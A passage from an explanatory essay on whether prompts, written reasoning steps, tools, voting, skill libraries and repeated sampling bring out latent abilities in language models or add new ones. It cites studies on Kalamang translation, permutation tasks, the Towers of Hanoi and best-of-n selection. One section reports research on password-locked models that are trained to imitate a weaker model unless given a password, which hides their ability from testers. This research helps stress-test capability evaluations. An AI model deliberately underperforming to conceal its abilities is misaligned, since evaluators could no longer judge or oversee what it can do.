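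Even when a good prompt exists, it may be hard to find. In *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*, Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025) point out that guarantees that such a prompt exists do not imply that any practical procedure could learn it. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a text prompt of limited length will make a given transformer perform a given task. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly.

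Yu and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of questions, text prompts of reasonable length cannot steer any transformer to every possible set of answers. Prompts that are short compared with the answer are too few to produce every answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts but 10¹⁰⁰ twenty-token answers. Very long prompts eventually swamp the question, so the model gives the same answer to different questions. Meyer and colleagues add that the amount a transformer can memorise from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, and that every transformer has a limit that lengthening the prompt cannot overcome.

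These negative theorems are about as remote from practice as the positive ones. They establish that no prompt can produce some answers, but most twenty-token sequences are gibberish that nobody wants. They also don't give a practical limit on prompt length. In 2024 a Gemini model with a grammar book of about 100,000 tokens in its prompt could still give usefully different translations of different sentences.

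### Translating from a grammar book

That book describes Kalamang, a language with about 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) used it to examine an earlier result. The benchmark Machine Translation from One Book had given models the grammar, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 Kalamang-English sentence pairs. It reported that models could learn to translate the language from this material in the prompt. Because the first grammar of Kalamang appeared only in 2022, Aycock and colleagues treat the language as unseen in training.

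They wanted to know which part of the book helped, so they separated its examples (sentences and words with English translations) from its grammar explanations and put different parts in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how much the model's translation overlaps with a reference translation in short runs of characters and words.

| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
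|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Grammatical explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word analysis | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The whole book roughly tripled the score, but nearly all of the gain came from its examples. Explanations make up more than four fifths of the text, yet adding them to the best set of examples changed the score by only +0.7 points when translating into Kalamang and −0.3 when translating into English. Adding 400 more sentence pairs to the whole book raised the scores to 43.7 and 46.1. The explanations alone scored higher than an empty prompt, perhaps because they mention Kalamang words in passing.

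Models may still be able to use grammar. When Aycock and colleagues asked the model to choose between a correct sentence and a scrambled one, a prompt that listed the language's grammatical features in standardised categories worked better than the whole book. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) describes training models to make better use of varied language material in their prompts. How much a prompt can help therefore depends partly on skills in the weights, and a result for one 2024 model may not hold for later ones.

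The Kalamang case is strong evidence against the claim that prompts add nothing. Without the material, the model could hardly translate at all, and no rewording of the request would have given it the Kalamang word for "dog". That knowledge came from the linguist who wrote the book and the speakers who supplied the sentences. To check where the improvement came from, Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller translation model on the book's examples. When translating into Kalamang, this model came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book, so the examples were valuable whether they went into the prompt or the weights.

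A defender of the elicitation view can still correctly say that Gemini's weights supplied the general skill of translating from examples. The best description is probably that Gemini used this skill to apply knowledge of Kalamang from the prompt. Under the four-part definition of capability, the system with the book in its prompt can do something that the model can't do with a plain request alone.

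### Capabilities hidden behind a password

An evaluator testing what is in the weights would have to rule out prompts like the Kalamang book. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), say that a model possesses a capability if it shows it under some "reasonable" prompt, one that doesn't itself provide the capability. For translating single words from French, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. By this standard, Gemini's success with the Kalamang book does not show that it already had the capability.

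Failure is even harder to interpret, because there may always be a better untried prompt. To study this, Greenblatt and colleagues made models with hidden capabilities they knew about in advance. They trained a fairly strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. In the programming experiments, for example, a model with 7 billion weights imitated the poor code of one with 1 billion. Someone testing it without the password would see only poor code, although the ability to write much better code was in the weights.

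A password contains no information about programming, so adding it to the prompt can only elicit an ability the model already has. Password-locked models therefore show that a model can have a capability that nobody has managed to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues also used them to test whether fine-tuning could recover the hidden performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. One example can hardly teach a model to program, which supports the idea that fine-tuning uncovered an existing ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning could also unlock capabilities that the researchers had locked with a different password.

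When good demonstrations were unavailable, reinforcement learning often recovered most of the performance, provided that somebody could judge the answers. Demonstrations from a weaker model were less effective, raising performance above that model's own level but often leaving it well below what the password would unlock. This matters most for capabilities that the testers lack and so cannot demonstrate.

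These locks are artificial, and capabilities hidden for other reasons may be harder or easier to recover. But Greenblatt and colleagues found broadly similar results when they built the lock into models trained from scratch. They also note that fine-tuning a model doesn't help estimate how much it would gain from tools or a scaffold.

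## Working steps, tools and stored notes

A prompt changes the text a model starts from. Written reasoning also adds computation, because a model runs once for every token it writes. A model that answers immediately has to fit the whole calculation into the run that produces the answer. If it first writes a thousand tokens of working, it runs a thousand more times, and each run can use what the earlier ones wrote.

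### Why written steps matter

A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes every position in the text in parallel, but if each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, the calculation can advance only from one layer to the next. The number of layers therefore limits how many such steps fit into one run, however long the problem is.

Suppose red, blue, green, yellow and white balls sit in positions 1 to 5, and the model has to follow a long list of swaps. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 gives blue, green, red, yellow, white. The same swaps in the opposite order give green, red, blue, yellow, white. Since order matters, the model can't just count how often each swap occurs. Each rearrangement is called a permutation, and following the list means composing permutations.

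Writing down each intermediate result makes this easy. In one such task, from *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the model writes out the full arrangement after every swap. At each step it only has to read the latest arrangement, apply the next swap and write down the result, which is no harder at the thousandth swap than at the first.

Without written steps, a network can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 swaps, so a network with enough layers could handle that list in a single run. But each doubling of the list adds a round, and the network can't add layers. Most complexity theorists believe that no method works in a fixed number of rounds for lists of every length. On that assumption, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li,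 Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision cannot compose arbitrarily long lists without written steps. With written steps, one or two layers are enough, according to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025).

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the task. The answer was a number from 1 to 5, and without written steps the networks mostly scored about 20 per cent, the same as guessing. With written steps, even networks with few layers solved it. Training on worked steps also gives a network more information about the task, which could have explained the improvement. To check this, the researchers trained control networks to predict the intermediate arrangements but did not let them write the arrangements down and read them back. These networks did not solve the task well either.

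According to the proof in the same paper, reading back helps because the model can compute one gate of a logic circuit with each token it writes. Writing the token returns the result to the first layer, where the next run can build on it, so with T written tokens a transformer can do anything that a circuit of T gates can do. Li and colleagues use this to explain an earlier experiment in which replacing the working with a row of dots of the same length gave no better results than answering directly.

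How much writing out steps helps depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of n adds little. A number proportional to n is enough to simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The ball problem can be treated as one, with a state for each of the 120 possible arrangements. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. For an input of 1,000 tokens, the three numbers of steps might be 10, 1,000 and a million.

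There is also no length beyond which more steps stop helping. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that, when r is at least n, transformers can solve problems with r^1.01 steps that they cannot solve with r steps. The same holds for any exponent above 1.

Merrill and Sabharwal warn that training may not find the weights these proofs describe, a limitation shared by most of the theorems about prompts. These proofs also rely on simplified attention or, in Li and colleagues' case, allow a different network for each input length.

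Still, they rule out a simple version of the elicitation view, in which written reasoning only uncovers an answer the model could have given straight away. For long enough lists of swaps, a single run cannot compute the answer. Guessing repeatedly among the 120 arrangements would not help without an evaluator to pick out the right one.

However, the written steps add no outside information. The model works out each arrangement from the prompt and a swapping rule already in its weights. Writing out the steps gives it more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. A defender of the elicitation view can fairly say that the model already had the skill for each step but needed these extra resources to complete the calculation.

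### A universal computer made from a language model

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that transformers with suitably designed weights can simulate any Turing machine if they have unlimited written steps. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, and a universal one can run any program, given enough time and memory. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) showed in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that an existing model could also simulate any Turing machine.

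"Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal" translates a small universal machine into a Lag system, which is a list of rules for rewriting a string of symbols. At each step, the first two symbols determine which rule applies. The rule adds one or two symbols to the end of the string and removes the first symbol. If the string is ABCD and the rule for AB adds X, the next string is BCDX. The system had 2,027 rules, and with a single system prompt (fixed instructions placed before every input), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all of them correctly.

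In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) cut the list to 1,857 rules and repeated the demonstration on a Llama 4 model with downloadable weights, so other people can check it. Software gives the model the system prompt and the next two symbols, adds the model's output to the end of the string and moves along by one symbol. With randomness switched off, the same pair always produces the same output, so testing each rule once is enough to prove that the simulation stays correct for any program, however long it runs.

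The same paper extends the result to networks with random weights. These cannot follow a written prompt, so Lewandowski and colleagues kept the random network frozen and trained a codebook consisting of two other networks, an encoder that turns each of the 249 symbols into a vector and a decoder that turns vectors back into symbols. They tried three designs for the random network, with 30 random starting points each. At a vector length of 64, every run learned a codebook that got all 1,857 rules right.

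They conclude that training improves a model's programmability, which is how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour. They argue that training does not give the model its computational expressiveness, meaning the range of computations it can carry out. If so, a language model fails at reasoning or planning because it lacks a suitable prompt, not because of an inherent computational limit.

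That conclusion depends on how much of the work the frozen network does. The system prompt for Llama contains all the rules, so the model only has to look up a pair of symbols and copy out the entry. Doing this without mistakes takes some skill, but a few lines of ordinary code could do it too. The surrounding software supplies the loop and the unlimited memory, which together turn almost anything that can look up entries in a table into a universal computer.

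The codebook contributes even more when the frozen network is random, because random weights contain no information about the task, as in Hsu and Lai's construction. The task had to be learned outside the frozen network, by an encoder and decoder trained on the complete list of rules. The frozen network does combine two input vectors into an output, but training arranges the code vectors so that each output lands closest to the code for the correct symbol. The code vectors have plenty of room to store the rules. The outputs of all 1,857 rules would fit into about two kilobytes, and 249 vectors of length 64 contain 15,936 adjustable numbers.

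The result puts every computable ability within reach of frozen weights, but this is weak support for the elicitation view because it holds for untrained weights too. If being reachable made a capability latent, every network would qualify, as under the nonzero-probability standard, and calling a capability latent would not distinguish one network from another. Greenblatt and colleagues' standard for password-locked models, that a prompt must not itself provide the capability, would exclude both the list of rules and the codebook.

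Programmability is the more useful idea because it comes in degrees. It depends on how long the prompt must be, how hard it is to find and how much of the solution it must contain. A trained model can sort a list of names after a one-line request. The random network would need a trained codebook and a sorting program written for a tiny Turing machine. It would be extremely slow because the string works as a queue, so reaching one symbol can require cycling through the whole memory, with a model call for each symbol. Within realistic limits on effort and computation, training supplies much of what people mean by capability. Still, the universality result is a good reason to distrust claims that no prompt, number of steps or amount of memory would let a frozen model carry out some computable task.

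### What the model does and what the tool does

Tools let a model hand over part of a calculation, such as the arithmetic in 4,827 times 9,316. A model with a calculator still has to recognise that the problem calls for multiplication, write the expression in the required form and use the result, 44,968,332, correctly. Success shows that the model can set up the problem, but it does not show whether the model could multiply the numbers itself.

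*ASPIRE*, a robotics study by Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), provides a more complicated example. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, controlled a two-armed robot that had to solve a scrambled Rubik's Cube. The model turned the cube to see all its faces and read the colours from camera images. It then called a standard solver program, which returned the sequence of moves. For each move, the model chose where to place the grippers, and other software worked out the joint angles and a safe path. The model then checked the result in new images.

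The solver supplied the mathematics of the cube, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra can solve one on its own. The solver can't see or hold a cube. Together, the system could do something that neither the solver nor the model's text output could do alone, which fits the creation view. But much of the added capability came from the people who wrote the solver and the motion software. A human operator also gave written guidance and reset the scene between attempts.

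When the tool only runs a program that the model wrote, the method comes from the model, and the tool contributes fast and accurate execution. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes earlier findings about puzzles with long solutions. Models that made mistakes when they wrote out every move could still write a short Python function that produced the complete solution. This is closer to elicitation, since the model could already produce the method but couldn't reliably carry it out by itself.

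One way to tell these cases apart is to ask the model to write the tool. If it can write a working cube solver, a ready-made one mainly saves effort, but if it can't, the ready-made solver adds a method the model lacked. This test doesn't suit tools that supply facts, such as a camera or a search engine, because the model can't find out which way up the cube is by writing a program.

### How voting repairs long tasks

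If a model gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the whole task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For 1,000 steps the chance is about 1 in 23,000, and for a million it is practically zero. A model can therefore have every skill a long task requires and still almost never finish it.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, dealt with this by voting on every step. Their system asks the model for the same step repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is correct with probability p and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the correct answer wins with probability

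pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At 99 per cent accuracy, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in 970,000 steps, which gives a 34 per cent chance of completing roughly a million steps without a mistake. A lead of four raises that chance to 99 per cent and takes an average of about 4.1 votes per step. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task 1,000 times longer needs a lead only one or two votes larger.

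Voting on complete solutions would work much less well, because hardly any would be correct. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed to reach a given reliability grows exponentially with the number of steps covered by each vote.

The method was tested on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier 2025 test, leading reasoning models did well only up to five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves.

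The system used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without special training for long reasoning. For each step, the model received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return one move and the resulting position. The system accepted an answer once it led every other answer by three votes. The software discarded answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because preliminary tests had linked both problems to confused reasoning. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

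In this experiment, the system solved a puzzle that its model could not solve directly, even with many attempts at the whole solution. No external evaluator told the system which moves were right, so the improvement came from splitting up the task and comparing the model's own answers. But people supplied the strategy and decided how to divide the work, and a short conventional program can solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept both points and present the experiment as a test of execution, not of the insight needed to find a strategy.

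The formula also shows that voting lowers accuracy when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. If the model gets a step right only 40 per cent of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of success on that step to 23 per cent, and a lead of ten cuts it to under 2 per cent.

Pushkin and Abbé found this problem in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces change places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Their prompts also supplied the solution strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces a side it got a few hard moves wrong over half the time. Taking more votes on those moves kept producing the same mistake. With 12 pieces a side, the puzzle takes only 168 moves, so the length of a task doesn't reliably predict whether voting will work.

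The model could still get some of the hard moves right. Pushkin and Abbé changed the system so that, when votes disagreed, the model predicted the next eight moves instead of one. The system then combined predictions that started from the current position and the one before it. With this change, o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 pieces a side, while handling each move in isolation failed beyond 11. Different models also tended to fail on different moves, so a mixed group might do better than repeated votes from one model.

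### Notes and skill libraries

Voting systems discard nearly everything they produce once they have chosen a move, but a system that stores notes can carry lessons from one task to the next without changing its weights. ASPIRE, the system behind the Rubik's Cube experiment, does this with a library of written skills for controlling robots.

In the main experiments, a frozen Claude Opus 4.6 wrote robot programs, ran them in a simulator and examined records of what went wrong. In one task, a robot saw a radio on a table but kept failing to reach it. The records showed that its target positions were too close to the table, inside the margin the planning software kept clear to avoid collisions. The model rewrote the program to try approaches from several angles, and this worked. The library then stored a description of the failure, how the remedy works and when to apply it. The system accepts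 a new skill only after a fresh copy of the model has used it successfully on the original task.

Lu and colleagues tested whether these skills helped with new tasks. They built libraries from 0, 25, 50 or 90 short household tasks and gave the model 20 longer tasks that it had not practised. Half of these had objects in new positions, and the other half changed the task itself. The model wrote one program for each task without debugging, and the researchers ran each program on 50 layouts. The table gives the average success rate and some individual results, in per cent.

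| Longer task | No skills | Skills from 25 tasks | Skills from 50 tasks | Skills from 90 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 4.7 | 13.7 | 21.5 | 30.5 |
| Stove and coffee pot, objects moved | 0 | 30 | 84 | 100 |
| Both coffee pots on stove, task changed | 0 | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| Soup and tomato sauce, task changed | 78 | 68 | 2 | 70 |
| Mugs on two plates, task changed | 16 | 28 | 8 | 0 |
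| Mug in microwave, objects moved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average rose more than sixfold with the same weights. An earlier robot-programming system, which could retry during the test, scored 3.8 per cent, about the same as ASPIRE without skills, so the library explains nearly all of ASPIRE's advantage here. The individual results are much less consistent. Some of the variation may be luck, because each figure depends on a single model-written program, and one bad choice in it could spoil all 50 runs.

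The skills also helped on a different, physical robot. With GPT-5.5 writing the programs, adding a skill learned in simulation raised successful lifts of a drinks can from 13 to 19 out of 20 trials. Success at opening and pushing a drawer rose from 0 to 11 out of 20, and the model used about a quarter as many tokens on debugging.

The Rubik's Cube robot also kept notes, and its average time per face turn fell from about 17 minutes in the first attempt to 3 minutes in the third. This is weaker evidence of learning because the first attempt failed after three turns, while the third lasted 25 turns, so the time for fixed steps such as reading the colours could be spread over many more turns.

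A skill library resembles the Kalamang grammar book in that the model gets the information through its prompt, but ASPIRE produces its own material. Its library keeps only repairs that worked in the simulator, and those test results, like the scores in the circle-packing loop, were never in the weights. This is true even if the frozen model generated every repair, as a defender of the elicitation view can say.

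Several things limit how far such a library can grow. ASPIRE checks a skill only when it enters the library, so old entries can become outdated, repeat one another or mislead the model on a new task. More notes also make it harder to pick out the relevant ones, and the model can take in only so much text at once. The library also can't make the robot sense or do anything that its programming interface doesn't allow.

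The frozen model also has to be good enough to find repairs and use them. Lu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 do a second round of debugging on five low-scoring tasks, using the finished library. Four improved, including one that rose from 0 to 72 per cent, although the extra debugging may account for some of the gain. The fifth, putting the mug in the microwave, stayed at zero. In a separate test in which every model started with an empty library and could debug its programs, success ranged from 15 per cent with GPT-6 Luna, a weaker OpenAI model, to 99 per cent with Claude Opus 5.5.

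## Repeated attempts and selection

Unlike a skill library, which carries lessons from one attempt to the next, independent sampling makes each attempt separately, and an evaluator or a person keeps the best answer. It is the clearest case of elicitation because the frozen model wrote that answer by itself in response to an ordinary prompt, and the method added only more attempts and a choice among them.

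### What more attempts achieve

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.001, 1,000 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one correct answer, and 3,000 give 95 per cent. In general, reaching a 95 per cent chance takes about 3/p attempts.

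For some values of p, no feasible budget is enough. Suppose a solution needs 100 steps and the model has a 10% chance of getting each one right, so that p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A computer making a billion attempts a second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10²⁶ attempts, and the chance that any of them had succeeded would be about 4 in 10⁷⁴.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Pythia-160M, a tiny model even for 2024, solved 0.27 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems with one attempt and 57 per cent with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which asks models to fix real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time scored 43 per cent with one attempt.

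Some of these successes could have been lucky guesses, which would not count as a capability on Harding and Sharadin's account. To check, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to school mathematics problems in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached the correct answer. The reasoning was valid in over 90 per cent of them, and mostly valid even on problems the model rarely solved.

More attempts did not always help. On a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B's score rose from 0.02 to 7.1 per cent, but every Pythia model scored zero even after 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included less code. That explanation would fit the elicitation view, which holds that repeated sampling can only bring out what training made reasonably likely.

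Scores on a whole test rise more slowly than the formula for a single problem suggests, because problems differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from Brown and colleagues' data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the mathematics problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If they had all been equally hard, the model would have solved 96 per cent of them within ten attempts, but it solved 61 per cent because it almost never succeeded on 44 of the 128.

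*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how the hardest problems affect the average failure rate. If per-attempt success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Going from 10 attempts to 100 cuts it from 9 per cent to 1 per cent. On a single problem with a success rate of 0.1, the same increase cuts the failure rate from 35 per cent to 0.003 per cent. After many attempts, nearly all the remaining failures come from problems with very low success rates.

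### How far selection can move the output

Best-of-n selection means drawing n answers and keeping the one that an evaluator scores highest. This makes good answers more likely than they would be in a single attempt. The usual measure of how much selection changes the distribution of answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the answers that selection returns, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes each answer. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

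To work out the divergence, rank every answer the model might give from worst to best, and let u be the chance that a single attempt scores lower than a given answer. If ties are negligible, u for a single attempt is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n attempts falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at position u by n × uⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that factor is

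log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats, which is 8.5 bits.

Many earlier papers treated this formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound another way. The true figure can be much lower. For example, if a model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, selection can add at most one bit, however large n is.

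Beirami and colleagues' formula for the selected answers also implies that best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely. With 1,000 attempts, an answer whose probability was 10⁻¹⁰⁰ still has a probability of at most 10⁻⁹⁷.

Selection adds only a few bits of information, which come from the evaluator. Specifying one arbitrary token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, twice as many as the evaluator supplies by choosing among 1,000 complete answers. Everything else in a long answer comes from the model and its prompt. This is the best mathematical support for describing repeated sampling as elicitation.

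A few bits can still be very valuable, like the right few digits of a safe's combination. The bound also doesn't measure whether the evaluator chose well. An evaluator that always prefers the longest answer can change the output just as much without making it more correct.

### Correct answers that nobody recognises

pass@k counts a problem as solved if a correct answer appears anywhere among the attempts. A user needs the system to find that answer too. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define the generation-verification gap as pass@k minus the share of problems for which the system selects a correct answer.

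On competition mathematics, Brown and colleagues found a very large gap between how often a model produces a correct answer and how often that answer can be picked out. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem, pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. They tried selecting answers by majority vote and with a reward model, a network trained to score answers, but the best of these methods improved only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. A majority vote can't find a correct answer that appears in only three of 10,000 attempts.

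Iyengar gives a formula for how an unreliable evaluator limits success. Suppose the system submits a random answer from those the evaluator accepts. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. After N attempts, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

(a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

More attempts bring the second factor close to 1, but they leave a ÷ s, the share of accepted answers that are correct, unchanged.

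If p = 0.001, as in the earlier example, and the evaluator accepts every correct answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones, then a is 0.001 and s is about 0.011. With 3,000 attempts, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one is correct, but only a 9 per cent chance that the system submits a correct answer. If the evaluator accepted only 1 in 100,000 wrong answers, the system would submit a correct answer about 94 per cent of the time.

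Extra attempts can do harm. Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, assigned a penalty to wrong programs that pass their tests, such as code with a subtle bug. With this penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. The researchers explain that a model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to harder tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

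More evaluators help only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, each graded by eight language models. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models, so taking the majority of nine gradings instead of using one made almost no difference. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine gradings raised the success rate by 1 to 5 percentage points.

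Stronger models also make errors that are harder to catch. Iyengar studied a set of programming problems that had both simple original tests and more thorough ones. Of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, 1.5 per cent passed the original tests, compared with 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o.

Better evaluators can close much of the gap. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined scores from many reward models and language models, giving more weight to those they estimated to be more accurate. With this evaluator choosing among its answers, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 87.7 per cent on a group of reasoning and mathematics tests, compared with 86.7 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini, which had extensive extra training for reasoning. The correct answers were already among Llama's attempts. But the evaluators were also large trained networks, so some of the knowledge needed to recognise those answers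 came from outside Llama's weights.

No single evaluator suits every task. In Iyengar's tests on answers from a related Llama model, this combined score selected a correct answer for 86 to 93 per cent of mathematics problems but only about 43 per cent of GPQA questions. A single grading by one randomly chosen model did better on GPQA.

### Power sampling

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) used the model's own probabilities instead of an outside evaluator. Their method, power sampling, aims to produce each complete answer x with a probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the model's original probability of writing x and α is above 1. They mainly used α = 4, so an answer that was originally twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

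Low-temperature sampling, a common technique, does something similar one token at a time. It raises the probability of each possible next token to the power α, rescales the results to add up to one and then draws a token. Karan and Du use a two-token example to show that the two methods are not equivalent. The possible answers are ab, with probability 0.40, and ba and bb, with 0.25 each, while aa has probability zero. These add up to 0.90, but only their ratios matter. Let α = 2.

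Low-temperature sampling starts by comparing the first tokens. Answers starting with a have a total probability of 0.40, and those starting with b have 0.50. Squaring these totals gives 0.16 and 0.25, so low-temperature sampling chooses b about 61 per cent of the time. Power sampling squares the probability of each complete answer before adding them up. This gives 0.40² = 0.16 for the one answer starting with a and 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 for the two starting with b, so power sampling chooses an answer starting with a about 56 per cent of the time.

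The most likely complete answer is ab, but low-temperature sampling tends to miss it by starting with b, because b's two mediocre continuations together are more likely than a's one good continuation. Similarly, in a long solution, sampling can favor a first step that fits many weak arguments over one that leads to a single strong argument.

Nobody can calculate the target probabilities exactly, because that would mean adding up p(x)^α over every possible text. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from the 1950s that needs only the ratio between two candidates:

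1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens with low-temperature sampling.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end.
3. The software calculates the ratio r below. It switches to the new version if r is at least 1, and otherwise switches with probability r.
4. After ten rewrites, the model adds another block and the process repeats, until the answer is finished or reaches 3,072 tokens.

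r = (p(new)^α ÷ p(old)^α) × (q(old) ÷ q(new))

Here q is the chance that the rewriting step would produce each version from the other. The first fraction favours the version with the higher probability under the model, and the second corrects for the rewriting step proposing some versions more often than others. With enough rewrites, the results would follow the target distribution. On a typical mathematics problem, the whole procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer.

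Karan and Du compared power sampling with ordinary sampling, low-temperature sampling and reinforcement learning on MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, a standard method, and rewarded the models for correct answers to mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with one final answer per question.

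| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
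| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on mathematics for the two Qwen models and beat it on programming, which the training had not covered. The Phi comparison is less informative, because reinforcement learning barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. Much of the improvement from power sampling can be had with low-temperature sampling alone, which takes almost no extra computation. On MATH500, low-temperature sampling achieved 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained with power sampling.

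These results are strong evidence for latent capability. The weights did not change, and only the model's own probabilities guided the sampling, so the information that separated good answers from bad ones must already have been in the weights. Karan and Du did choose α and the number of rewrites partly by seeing what scored well, but accuracy changed little once α reached 2. They also found that ordinary sampling solved about as many MATH500 problems as power sampling when given enough attempts at each one. Power sampling therefore seems mostly to help the model give, on its first try, answers it could already produce.

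### Where power sampling falls short

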